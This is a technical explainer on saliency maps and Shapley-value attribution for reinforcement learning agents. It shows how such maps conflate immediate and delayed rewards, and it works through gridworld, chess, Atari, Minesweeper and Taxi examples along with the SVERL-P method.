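# Saliency maps and delayed consequences in reinforcement learning: what attributions on the current input miss, and the alternatives

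## What does a saliency map of a trained agent measure?

A saliency map is a heat map drawn over a neural network's input, with bright areas marking the parts to which the network's output is most sensitive. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers, then applied them to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Unlike a classifier, which gives one label to one image, an agent takes thousands of actions in a row, many of them for rewards that arrive much later. The map still covers only the input at a single moment. The colours measure quite different things in different kinds of map, so what a reader can conclude depends on the kind of map used.

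### States, actions and expected rewards

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At step t the agent receives a state sₜ, a description of its situation, and picks an action aₜ. The environment then returns a numerical reward rₜ and a new state. In an Atari game, the usual test bed for this research, the state is the picture on the screen, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is the change in the score. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes.

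The agent learns to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from now on:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now.

Future rewards are uncertain, so the agent works with expectations. The state value V is the return to expect from a state if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value is the return to expect if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards:

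V(s) = E[Rₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Rₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would do on average. For a driver on an empty road, the state value is high, but no lane has much advantage over another.

Agents differ in which of these quantities their networks compute. Value-based agents estimate Q-values and take the action with the highest, while policy-based agents learn the policy directly (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The deep Q-network (DQN) is value-based and outputs one Q-value per action. An actor-critic agent outputs both a policy (the actor) and a state value (the critic). *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) describes a Q-network that estimates state value and advantage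 in separate streams and then combines them.

A single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Atari agents therefore typically receive a short stack of recent frames, often four, as their state. Some receive one frame at a time and store information about earlier frames in an internal memory.

Most of the maps discussed here are post-hoc explanations, meaning that researchers compute them from a trained agent without changing it. The main exception is the attention map, which usually comes from a module the designer builds into the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 32 works up to 2024 with saliency maps of agents. Fifteen use attention, ten perturb the input and seven use gradients.

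### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The gradient method takes one output of the network, f, and asks how fast it changes with each pixel sᵢ:

G(i) = |∂f(s) / ∂sᵢ|

Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes these derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass, so the map takes little computation. It has the same height and width as the input. With several outputs, the derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, which gives Jacobian saliency its name. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea through a linear approximation. Near the current state, Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w is the gradient. If a pixel has a large weight in w, a small change to that pixel is enough to move the Q-value.

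What a saliency map measures depends on the choice of f. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) applies the method to both the value and the policy of an agent that shoots monsters and gathers medical kits. In 2015 Wang and colleagues took separate gradients of their network's state-value and advantage streams in the racing game Enduro, and the two maps differed. The state value, which estimates how well the race is going, was sensitive to the score display and to the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage, which compares the possible actions, was hardly sensitive to anything unless a car was immediately in front.

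For either output, a gradient map shows which pixels would change that output most if they were altered by a tiny amount. The game itself never produces such changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) describes the gradient maps of its agents as generally poor in quality. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that a step along the gradient tends to lead away from any image the game could show.

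Grad-CAM, which also comes from image classification, highlights regions of the picture. Joo and Kim used it in 2019 on an actor-critic agent. A convolutional network turns the picture into feature maps, which are grids that record where on the screen some learned pattern occurs. As Saulières describes it, Grad-CAM runs the picture forward through the network, sends the gradient of one action's score backward, and uses it to compute an importance weight for each feature map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative sums to zero. The areas that stay bright contain the patterns that raise the chosen action's score. An enemy whose presence only lowers that score may not appear on the map, because the method discards negative sums.

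### Blurring, masking and SARFA

Perturbation methods change the picture visibly and record what happens to the output. They need no access to the inside of the network.

Greydanus and colleagues developed theirs on actor-critic agents that receive one frame of 80 × 80 pixels at a time and have a memory. They make a blurred copy B of the current frame I and choose a location on the screen. A soft round mask M has its peak at that location and fades towards zero around it. They then mix the two pictures, with ⊙ standing for multiplication pixel by pixel:

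I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

The result is the original frame with one smudge on it. They feed it to the network and score the location by the change:

policy score = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

value score = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here z is the list of logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. The procedure repeats at every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 smudged versions of each frame. It then enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the screen.

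A smudge on the ball in Pong makes the ball's position uncertain without removing it from the game. The policy map therefore shows how much losing detail at a spot shifts the agent's action logits, and the value map shows how much it shifts the predicted return. Both scores square the change, so a reader cannot tell a helpful object from a harmful one. The policy score also isn't specific to any one action. A smudge that raised every logit by the same amount would earn a high score without changing the action probabilities.

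Iyer and colleagues remove whole objects. An image-matching routine finds the objects on the screen, and the method paints over one of them with the background colour to get a new state s₋ₒ. The object's score is

Q(s, a) − Q(s₋ₒ, a)

for the chosen action a. It answers a question about a single Q-value: how much lower would the predicted return of this action be if the object were not there? The sign carries information this time. A positive score means that the object raises the predicted return, and a negative score means that the agent would expect to do better without it.

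Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) objected in *Explain Your Move* that these scores mark things with no bearing on the action. Their example is a chess position in which White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a knight protects the bishop. Removing White's queen makes every white move worse, so both methods mark the queen as salient, although it plays no part in the tactic. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move better. This changes the policy, so the blur method's policy score marks the pawn, although the Q-value of the move White played stays the same.

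Their own method is called SARFA, for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to one, where â is the chosen action:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Let s′ be the state without the feature. The drop in the chosen action's share is Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). SARFA then leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, and measures how far the removal has shifted them. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The final score S is the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity K:

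K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either of its terms is low, so a feature scores high only if removing it specifically lowers the value of the chosen action and leaves the ranking of the other actions mostly unchanged.

An invented example shows how far the scores can disagree. Suppose three moves have Q-values of 3, 1 and 1, and the agent plays the first. The formula of Greydanus and colleagues requires logits, so in the table, the Q-values serve as logits for that formula.

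| Piece removed | New Q-values | Greydanus and colleagues: change over all moves | Iyer and colleagues: change in the chosen move | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, −1, −1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Knight | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 3, 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.45 |

The masking score is the same for the queen and the knight, since the chosen move loses 2 either way. The score over all moves ranks the queen far ahead. SARFA gives the queen no importance and ranks the knight highest, as Puri and colleagues intended. The factor K lowers the pawn's score only from 0.48 to 0.45, and the remaining score reflects another move catching up with the chosen one. SARFA identifies which features make the agent prefer the chosen action to the others it could have taken.

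In 2019 Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the important pieces. SARFA separated marked from unmarked pieces with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and chess players solved more puzzles with its maps than without them. However, the moves came from Stockfish, a chess program that searches through positions, and a map can match the experts' judgment without matching what the agent used.

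Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested saliency maps against the DQN agents they were meant to explain, using four Atari games. They started from a completely obscured frame, uncovered the pixels that a map ranked highest, 84 at a time, and recorded how quickly the network's output recovered. A DQN's Q-value combines the value of the situation with the advantage of the action, so they tracked the Q-value and the advantage separately. When black covered the pixels, SARFA did best on the advantage in three of the four games. On the Q-value, the best method in two games was plain occlusion, which slides a black square over the screen and measures the fall in the chosen action's Q-value. All the other methods regularly marked the in-game score, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. The score is a good indicator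 of how the game is going but helps little in choosing the next move. The ranking of methods changed when random noise covered the pixels instead of black, so these results depend on how the pixels were hidden as much as on the maps.

### Shapley values

Puri and colleagues name several limits of SARFA. It only removes features, so it cannot show that an empty square mattered. Some removals produce positions that the rules forbid. SARFA also scores each feature alone, ignoring how features depend on one another, and this limit applies equally to the blur and masking scores.

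The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with that dependence. For example, an agent's Q-value for walking to a locked door might be 0 if the input contains neither key nor door, 2 with the key alone, 0 with the door alone and 10 with both. Removing one feature at a time from the full input gives the key a score of 10 and the door a score of 8. These scores add up to 18, although the two features together raise the Q-value by only 10. The Shapley value instead averages how much a feature adds over all the orders in which the features could be added. The key adds 2 if it comes first and 10 if it comes after the door, so its Shapley value is 6. The door adds 0 if it comes first and 8 if it comes after the key, so its Shapley value is 4, and the two values add up to 10.

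With n features, and with v(S) for the output when the network sees only the set S, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. It gives the feature's share of the gap between the output with everything visible and the output with nothing visible. The output may be an action's score or a predicted value, and the analyst has to decide what the network sees in place of a missing feature. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so in practice researchers use approximations, chiefly a family of methods called SHAP. Saulières counts 13 works that explain agents' actions this way, among them studies of traffic lights and of emergency control in power systems.

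### What early users reported

Heat maps suited game-playing agents because they require neither an exact model of the environment nor features prepared by hand, and an agent that learns from raw pixels comes with neither. Greydanus and colleagues point out that earlier explanations of reinforcement learning relied on one or the other. A layperson can also look at a heat map. Researchers hoped the maps would reveal things they could not learn from watching the agent play.

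Their 2017 Pong agent seemed to support this. It beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, the researchers believed that the agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. In the moments before the shot, the saliency map was bright on the agent's own paddle and dark almost everywhere else, including on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploits the game's predictability. This is plausible, but the map alone cannot establish it. The blur changes only the current frame and the agent has a memory, so an agent that had followed the ball over the preceding frames might produce the same map. In a preliminary test, the researchers reduced the memory signal by 1%, and the policy changed most just before the ball reached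 the paddle.

In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted one alien, and the critic's map highlighted the target as a hit approached. The researchers interpreted this as aiming rather than spraying shots. In Breakout, the value map highlighted the far left of the brick wall within 20 frames and continued to do so for the next 70 while the agent dug a tunnel there. Such interpretations go well beyond what the maps measure, and Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers had seldom tested them.

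One experiment by Greydanus and colleagues gives stronger evidence because they knew beforehand what the maps should show. At the top of the screen, they added a few pixels that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and they trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents got random values in the same place. The two kinds of agent were indistinguishable by their play, but in all three games the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints.

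The maps were also useful for studying agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents were sensitive to the maze's corridors but barely to the ghosts, which they failed to avoid. This led the researchers to examine the game's rewards, and they noticed that the agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it.

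## How can an accurate saliency map hide an action's delayed consequences?

Take an invented example. An agent stands in a room with an apple and a key, and taking one makes the other disappear. The apple is worth 3 points at once. The key is worth nothing in itself, but it opens a door that the agent reaches 10 steps later, and behind the door is a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-values are

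Q(apple) = 3

Q(key) = 10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.49

so the agent takes the key. It gives up 3 points now for 10 points later, and the length of the delay is part of the reason. If the walk to the door took 12 steps, the key would be worth only 2.82 and the agent would take the apple.

A saliency map from the moment of choice would probably highlight the key. Even if every value on the map were correct, a reader could wrongly conclude that the agent gets points for picking up keys. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) describes a more practical case, in which a warehouse robot crosses an empty stretch of floor. Its movement makes little sense to an onlooker who doesn't know it is heading for a free shelf.

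### One map for every delay

A Q-value is the expectation of a sum of rewards. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the rewards depend on one another. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, use this fact to prove that

Q(s, a) = Σₖ γᵏ E[rₜ₊ₖ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

where k counts the steps of delay, starting from 0. If the expected rewards vary smoothly with a pixel sᵢ, differentiating both sides gives

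∂Q(s, a) / ∂sᵢ = Σₖ γᵏ · ∂E[rₜ₊ₖ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a] / ∂sᵢ

The right-hand side contains one map for the reward now, one for the reward at the next step, and so on. The gradient map of Q is their discounted sum. Many different sets of maps have the same discounted sum, so a reader cannot recover the individual maps from the gradient map alone.

Other kinds of map have the same property. The masking score, Q(s, a) − Q(s₋ₒ, a), is the difference between two such sums, so it equals the discounted sum of the changes in each expected reward. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values of its terms. The blur method squares the change in the predicted value, but that value already combines rewards at different delays.

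To see what gets lost, suppose there are two more objects beside the key, and the agent always picks up all three together. One is a coin worth 3.49 points immediately. The other is a berry that gives 1 point immediately but makes the agent ill ten steps later, when it loses 2.87 points. The input contains a number for each object, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the rewards change in proportion to these numbers.

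| Object | Effect on the reward now | Effect ten steps later | Gradient of Q(key) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 0 | +10 | 3.49 |
| Coin | +3.49 | 0 | 3.49 |
| Berry | +1 | −2.87 | about 0 |

The key and the coin are equally bright on the saliency map, although the key's reward comes after ten steps and the coin's comes immediately. The berry adds 1 to the immediate reward and subtracts 2.87 from the reward ten steps later, but it is dark because these effects nearly cancel after discounting: 1 − 2.87 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.

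Exact cancellation requires carefully chosen numbers, but partial cancellation does not. If the illness subtracted 2 points, the berry would score 0.30, less than a third of its immediate effect. The result also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, the original berry would score −0.72 and stand out on the map, even though the room and the berry's effects are the same.

The map correctly shows the berry as dark, because adding the berry leaves the agent's expected return unchanged, and so the agent has no reason to seek or avoid it. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the berry has no consequences. The illness comes ten steps later, and the agent discounts it by almost two thirds. A person who has to deal with the illness may weigh it quite differently.

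Towers and colleagues illustrate the same loss in the Q-values themselves. Their drone can follow a path with four coins worth 1 point each or a path with a treasure chest worth 4 points. At γ = 0.95 the Q-values are close, 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest, even though the drone collects the coins one after another from the next step on and reaches the chest only at the end. They also note that the blur maps of Atari agents show a region's importance only for all future rewards together. Because a Q-value alone does not determine how the expected rewards are spread over time, they retrained agents to predict the reward at each step, which allowed separate maps for near and far rewards.

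### Maps of the policy

A policy network's score for an action measures how strongly the network favours that action and contains no predicted rewards. During training, good returns pushed up the score for taking the key, but the network doesn't need to compute those returns again when it acts.

Two agents could both always choose the key over the apple but have learned to do so for different rewards. One learned because the door pays 10 points. The other learned in a room without a door, where the key itself paid 3.49. If training happened to leave both with identical networks, their policy maps would also be identical, because a map depends only on the network and the input. No refinement of the mapping method could distinguish the agent that acts for a later reward from the one that acts for an immediate reward. The agents with hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues studied had learned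 by copying an expert, and the method produced policy maps for them just as readily.

In an actor-critic agent, the critic predicts the return, but usually for the state as a whole. Its saliency map merges rewards at all delays and doesn't compare the key with the apple. The actor's map covers the choice of action but not the expected consequences, so neither map shows which consequences the agent expects from each action.

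### Features that matter whatever the agent does

Suppose a gold star on the wall signals a bonus of 2 points for taking either object. The star raises Q(key) to 5.49 and Q(apple) to 5. On a map of Q(key), the star is more than half as bright as the key, but the agent would make the same choice without the star. The white queen in the chess example of Puri and colleagues is bright for the same reason.

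Long horizons make this worse. If an agent earns 1 point per step regardless of what it does, that income adds 100 points to every Q-value at γ = 0.99. The map can highlight anything on the screen that indicates this income, while the objects that determine the next move may change the Q-values by less than a point.

The map of Q(key) also leaves out the apple. The apple disappears when the agent takes the key, so its worth doesn't affect Q(key). Its worth does affect the choice, since the agent would have taken an apple worth 4 points instead. Mapping the difference Q(key) − Q(apple) solves both problems, because the star's score falls to 0, the apple gets −3 and the key keeps its 3.49. SARFA has the same aim and compares the chosen action with the alternatives. Neither approach separates rewards by delay, because the difference between two discounted sums is still a discounted sum.

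### Objects and events outside the current frame

If the door is in the next room instead, it has no pixels in the current picture, so even a complete map of that picture omits the object that explains the choice. The network's weights, which training adjusted over many episodes, hold the connection between the key and the reward. If an agent with a memory walked past the door a few steps earlier, the information is in its memory, which a map over pixels doesn't cover either.

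The blur method has a related limit. It blurs only the current frame, so an agent that remembers the key may hardly react when the blur covers it. The calculation also leaves out later frames, because the network processes the altered frame once and the game doesn't continue from there. If the game did continue, the key would be visible again one step later.

The score therefore measures how much one prediction changes when one picture changes. It doesn't measure whether an agent without a key would turn back, look for another or walk into a locked door. To find that out, someone has to remove the key from the game and run the agent again. Atrey and colleagues distinguish changes to the pixels from changes to the state of the game. Blurring and masking normally change only the pixels, and they can produce pictures that the game never would, so the network may not have learned a sensible response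 to them.

### Accurate predictions with misleading gradients

The formula for the gradient of Q describes the true Q-function, while a saliency map uses the gradient of a network that approximates it. Ordinary training compares the network's predictions with target values and doesn't check its slopes. *ARC* (2022), a paper on learning by imitation, proves how far the two can come apart. Take any smooth function f and add a tiny, rapid wave:

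g(x) = f(x) + ε sin(b(x − x₀))

The new function g never differs from f by more than ε, but its slope at x₀ is off by εb. With ε = 0.01 and b = 1,000, every prediction is correct to within 0.01 points, but the slope at x₀ is wrong by 10. The proof uses a constructed worst case, which doesn't measure how wrong the slopes of trained networks usually are.

More data doesn't guarantee that a learned critic has the right gradient. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) notes that an agent learns from a finite store of past experience, and that infinitely many functions pass exactly through any finite set of points but can have different slopes there. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) had already warned that a learned critic's gradient isn't guaranteed to be good, especially in networks built from rectifiers,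 units whose response has a sharp kink. Both papers concern training, because some algorithms improve the actor by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) applies the warning to the gradient with respect to the state, which a saliency map of the critic displays, and describes it as a noisy estimate of the true gradient.

The room with the key shows how this could mislead a reader. Put the door back in view, and suppose that in every training episode the room contained either both a key and a door or neither. Write k and d for their presence, each 0 or 1. Three networks could then predict the value of taking the key equally well:

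- 3.49k, which makes only the key bright
- 3.49d, which makes only the door bright
- 3.49kd, which makes both bright

Each map is accurate for its own network. Only the last network matches the environment, where the agent needs both objects to reach the reward. Nothing in the agent's past experience favours that network over the other two.

### The narrower question that a map answers correctly

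A gradient map still correctly measures sensitivity to very small changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if the changes are small enough, the plain gradient separates features that move the output noticeably from features that barely move it, without error. The proof covers any differentiable function, so it applies to a Q-network as well as to a classifier.

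An accurate saliency map is enough to answer some useful questions. The experiment with hint pixels tested whether an agent used certain pixels, which could be answered without considering delayed rewards. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) systematically studies saliency maps as a way to track what agents attend to. It describes a 2021 analysis in which the maps of Atari agents moved closer to human gaze patterns during training, while the agents' play improved. Findings like these are about the maps themselves and don't require explaining why an agent made a particular move.

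When γ = 0, Q(s, a) is just the expected reward for the current step, because all later terms in the sum are zero. The apple is worth 3 and the key nothing, so the agent takes the apple. The berry would now be worth its full point, because the illness no longer counts. Taking the apple may still have effects ten steps later, but the agent doesn't consider them, so an explanation of its choice can leave them out.

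Other faults remain at γ = 0, so delay does not cause them. The gold star still raises the value of both actions by 2. The network can still have the wrong slopes, and masking can still produce a picture that the game would never show. Classifiers have close counterparts of all three faults. A feature can raise the scores of all classes together, and the other two faults carry over directly. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) argues that a classifier's gradient can point mostly away from realistic images, as Greydanus and colleagues suspected of their Atari agents.

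### Limits that saliency maps share with image classifiers

The most general results on these shared limits concern methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the current output and the average output over some baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have on its own.

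Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these properties can make attributions useless for predicting what a small change to the input would do. With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the current output minus the baseline output, however the function behaves in between. If a Q-value is 3.49 now and 0 at the baseline, the feature gets 3.49 whether the Q-value is rising, flat or falling at the current input.

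With several features, the theorem assumes that the model's output can vary freely away from the current input, as it can in reasonably large neural networks. Under this assumption, for any attribution and any local behaviour, there is a model that has both. Using only the attribution to predict whether the output would rise or fall is therefore not guaranteed to be more accurate than guessing. In the worst case, a rule that recognises 80% of the rising cases recognises at most 20% of the falling ones, which is no better than tossing a coin weighted to land on "rise" 80% of the time.

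Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten on each of eight data sets, because a worst case may not be typical. They checked whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image data sets. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, so these results apply less directly to maps that blur or cover whole regions.

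Bilodeau and colleagues' result requires functions with many bends, but the later *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It proposes scoring the group as a whole, which in the room would mean one score for the key and door together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines models that perform equally well on correlated features, as the three networks in that room do, and finds that the same attribution method gives different results for them.

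Different methods also explain the same model differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). The survey traces much of the difference to choices that users rarely see, including what counts as a missing feature, which baseline to compare with and how to perturb the input.

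None of these choices concerns when an outcome occurs. The same impossibility theorem would apply even to a SHAP map for only the reward ten steps ahead. Conversely, a perfect attribution method applied to Q(key) would still give the key and the coin the same score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model directly, as many times as needed. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether a model responds to a 5% change in any of ten pixels, provided that its output cannot change too abruptly. The test would catch over 90% of such responses and raise no false alarms, but for a Q-network it would still only test the prediction of total future reward.

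## Does attributing the value function show which information the agent needs?

An agent's value function predicts future reward, and that prediction can differ from the reward the agent earns. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show that a feature can change the prediction without affecting anything the agent does, and that a feature the agent badly needs can leave the prediction unchanged. They were criticizing existing practice, such as studies of emergency control in power systems that computed SHAP values of an agent's value function to explain the agent.

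### Explaining a forecast

A Shapley value requires an output for every set of visible features. For a value function, Beechey and colleagues take the average value of all the states that the visible features leave open:

v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) V(s′)

C is the set of visible features and s_C their current values. The weight p(s′ | s_C) is the probability that an agent following its policy is in state s′, given those values. For a Q-value, the formula is the same with the action held fixed.

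V(s′) is the return of an agent that sees every feature. Hiding a feature therefore means predicting that return with less information, while the agent itself still acts on every feature. An agent that actually lost the feature might act differently and get a lower return, which the formula doesn't account for.

Gridworld-A, a grid with two columns and three rows, illustrates the consequence. Both squares in the top row are goals. The agent's only features are its coordinates x and y. It starts in a bottom square (state 1 or 2), loses 1 point per move, and gets 10 points for reaching a goal, with no discounting. The best move is always north, with a Q-value of 8 in the bottom squares, which are two moves from a goal, and 9 in the middle squares (states 3 and 4). The agent is in each of these four states equally often, which gives the following forecasts for state 1.

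| Visible | Possible states | Predicted return of North |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 |
| x = 1 | 1, 3 | 8.5 |
| y = 1 | 1, 2 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 |

Revealing y lowers the forecast by 0.5 whether it comes before or after x, so the Shapley value of y is −0.5. The value for x is 0. This attribution describes the forecast correctly, because y = 1 means that the agent is in the row further from the goal. But the agent doesn't need y, because it goes North and earns 8 from state 1 whether or not it knows y.

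Attributing the value function produces the opposite error in Tic-Tac-Toe. The agent plays X against a perfect opponent, so it can draw (0 points) or lose (−1) but never win. An optimal agent always draws, so its value function is 0 in every position. In one position, the opponent threatens to complete a line and the agent must block in the bottom-centre square. All nine squares get a Shapley value of 0 because the values being averaged are all 0. Yet an agent that couldn't see the opponent's two marks might play elsewhere and lose.

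Blur and masking maps of a critic have a similar limit, because the agent never acts on the altered picture.

### Explaining the choice of action

The obvious alternative is to attribute the policy. The calculation is the same, with the probability of an action in place of the value:

π_C(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′)

This is the probability that the agent would choose a if it saw only the features in C. The resulting Shapley values show which features led to the choice, but not whether the choice made any difference.

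Beechey and colleagues describe an agent planning the shortest route through a city. It reaches a junction where left and right are equally good, and its policy is to turn left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. Attribution correctly gives the sign a large score, because the sign is why the agent turned left. But the agent doesn't need the sign, since without it the agent would turn right and arrive just as soon.

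Policy scores can mislead even when the actions differ in quality. In one state of another small grid, Gridworld-C, the x coordinate adds more than y to the probability of the best move, North. But x also makes the worst move, East, more likely, so the two coordinates contribute equally to the return. A score for the probability of North leaves out the effect on East.

### Hiding features and measuring the return

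The remedy that Beechey and colleagues propose is SVERL-P, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning – Performance. It hides some features, works out how the agent would act without them, and measures the return that this altered agent actually gets. The local version hides the features in a single state s:

v_local(C) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s], where the agent follows π_C in s and π in every other state

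Putting v_local into the Shapley formula gives each feature's contribution to the return from s. In Gridworld-A both coordinates now get 0 in every state, and in the Tic-Tac-Toe position the opponent's two marks stand out.

The global version hides the features everywhere. It then averages the Shapley values over states, weighting each state by how often the original agent visits it:

v_global(C) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s], where the agent follows π_C in every state

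Φᵢ = Σ p(s) φᵢ(v_global, s)

In Gridworld-B, a slightly harder grid, state 1 is in the bottom-left corner with a gap above it, so the agent has to go East to state 2 and then North through states 3 and 4 to the goal. If the agent moves into the gap or a wall, it loses a point and stays where it was. It starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability, so it spends one seventh of its moves in state 1 and two sevenths in each of the others. With both coordinates hidden, it therefore goes North with probability 6/7 and East with probability 1/7. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) work through the local returns for states 1 and 2, and the same rule gives those for states 3 and 4.

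| State | Return, nothing visible | Only x | Only y | Both | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.83 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 7.83 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 8.83 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In state 1, an agent that sees neither coordinate needs seven attempts on average to go East, and the six wasted moves reduce its return from 6 to 0. In state 2, seeing only y is worse than seeing neither coordinate, because it narrows the possibilities to states 1 and 2, which raises the probability of going East into the wall from 1/7 to 1/3.

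Beechey and colleagues (2023) reported global scores of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. Applying the two global formulas to this grid by hand gives about 0.86 and 0.36, so the order of the two coordinates is more reliable than the published values.

These grids have unusually simple policies or values, so Beechey and colleagues also compared the methods in every state of a random grid with 80 open squares. SVERL-P and the Shapley values of the value function differed throughout.

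### Minesweeper and Taxi

The Minesweeper board has 16 squares, two hidden mines and about 175,000 possible states, which is too many to work out by intuition which square matters. In two successive positions, the same square had by far the largest SVERL-P score. It was unopened in the first position, and the agent opened it next. Beechey and colleagues then found that it was the only square whose number showed exactly where the second mine was. Several squares showed where the first mine was, so none of them was essential.

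In the second position, the two unopened squares hiding mines had negative scores. This may be because seeing that a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. Beechey and colleagues could not confirm this with SVERL-P, so they also computed Shapley values of the policy, which were positive for opening those squares.

In Taxi, the agent must pick up a passenger and drive them to a destination. It loses 1 point for each action, earns 20 for a correct drop-off, and loses another 10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. While the passenger is still waiting, the passenger's location has a large positive attribution score and the destination has a negative one. An agent that sees the destination but not the passenger is more likely to head for the destination too early.

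The Taxi results also show how easy it is to find a plausible explanation for a score, even when the score belongs to a different feature. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that y mattered much more than x because seeing y kept the taxi from attempting a pick-up in the wrong place. In 2025, they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. They still considered their reasoning partly right, but it had covered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages.

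### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

In the 2025 framework, attributing the policy explains behaviour, local SVERL-P explains outcomes, and attributing the value function explains predictions. Value-function attribution is therefore legitimate when the reader wants to understand the predictions, which is a more favourable view of the method than the 2023 paper took.

A fuller version of the road-sign example, in which each sign has an arrow and a distance, shows all three. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and both turns are equally good. At the second, it points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn ends the trip. The car loses 1 point per action and gets 10 for arriving, so its return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The arrow and the distance get equal scores in this example, so one number is enough for both.

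| Junction | Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | Outcome: actual return | Prediction: forecast return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The behaviour scores are the same at both junctions, although only the second turn affects the return. Without the sign, the car would choose at random at the second junction and average 4 points instead of 9. The two features share the difference of 5. The prediction scores reflect how close the car is to its destination.

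The scores for one feature can even have opposite signs. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a small version of Mastermind, where the player has three attempts to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right position, which leaves AB and BA. The clue's scores for behaviour and outcome are positive because it helps the agent choose a good second guess. Its score for prediction is negative because a clue of zero would have left only BB and made the next guess certain to succeed.

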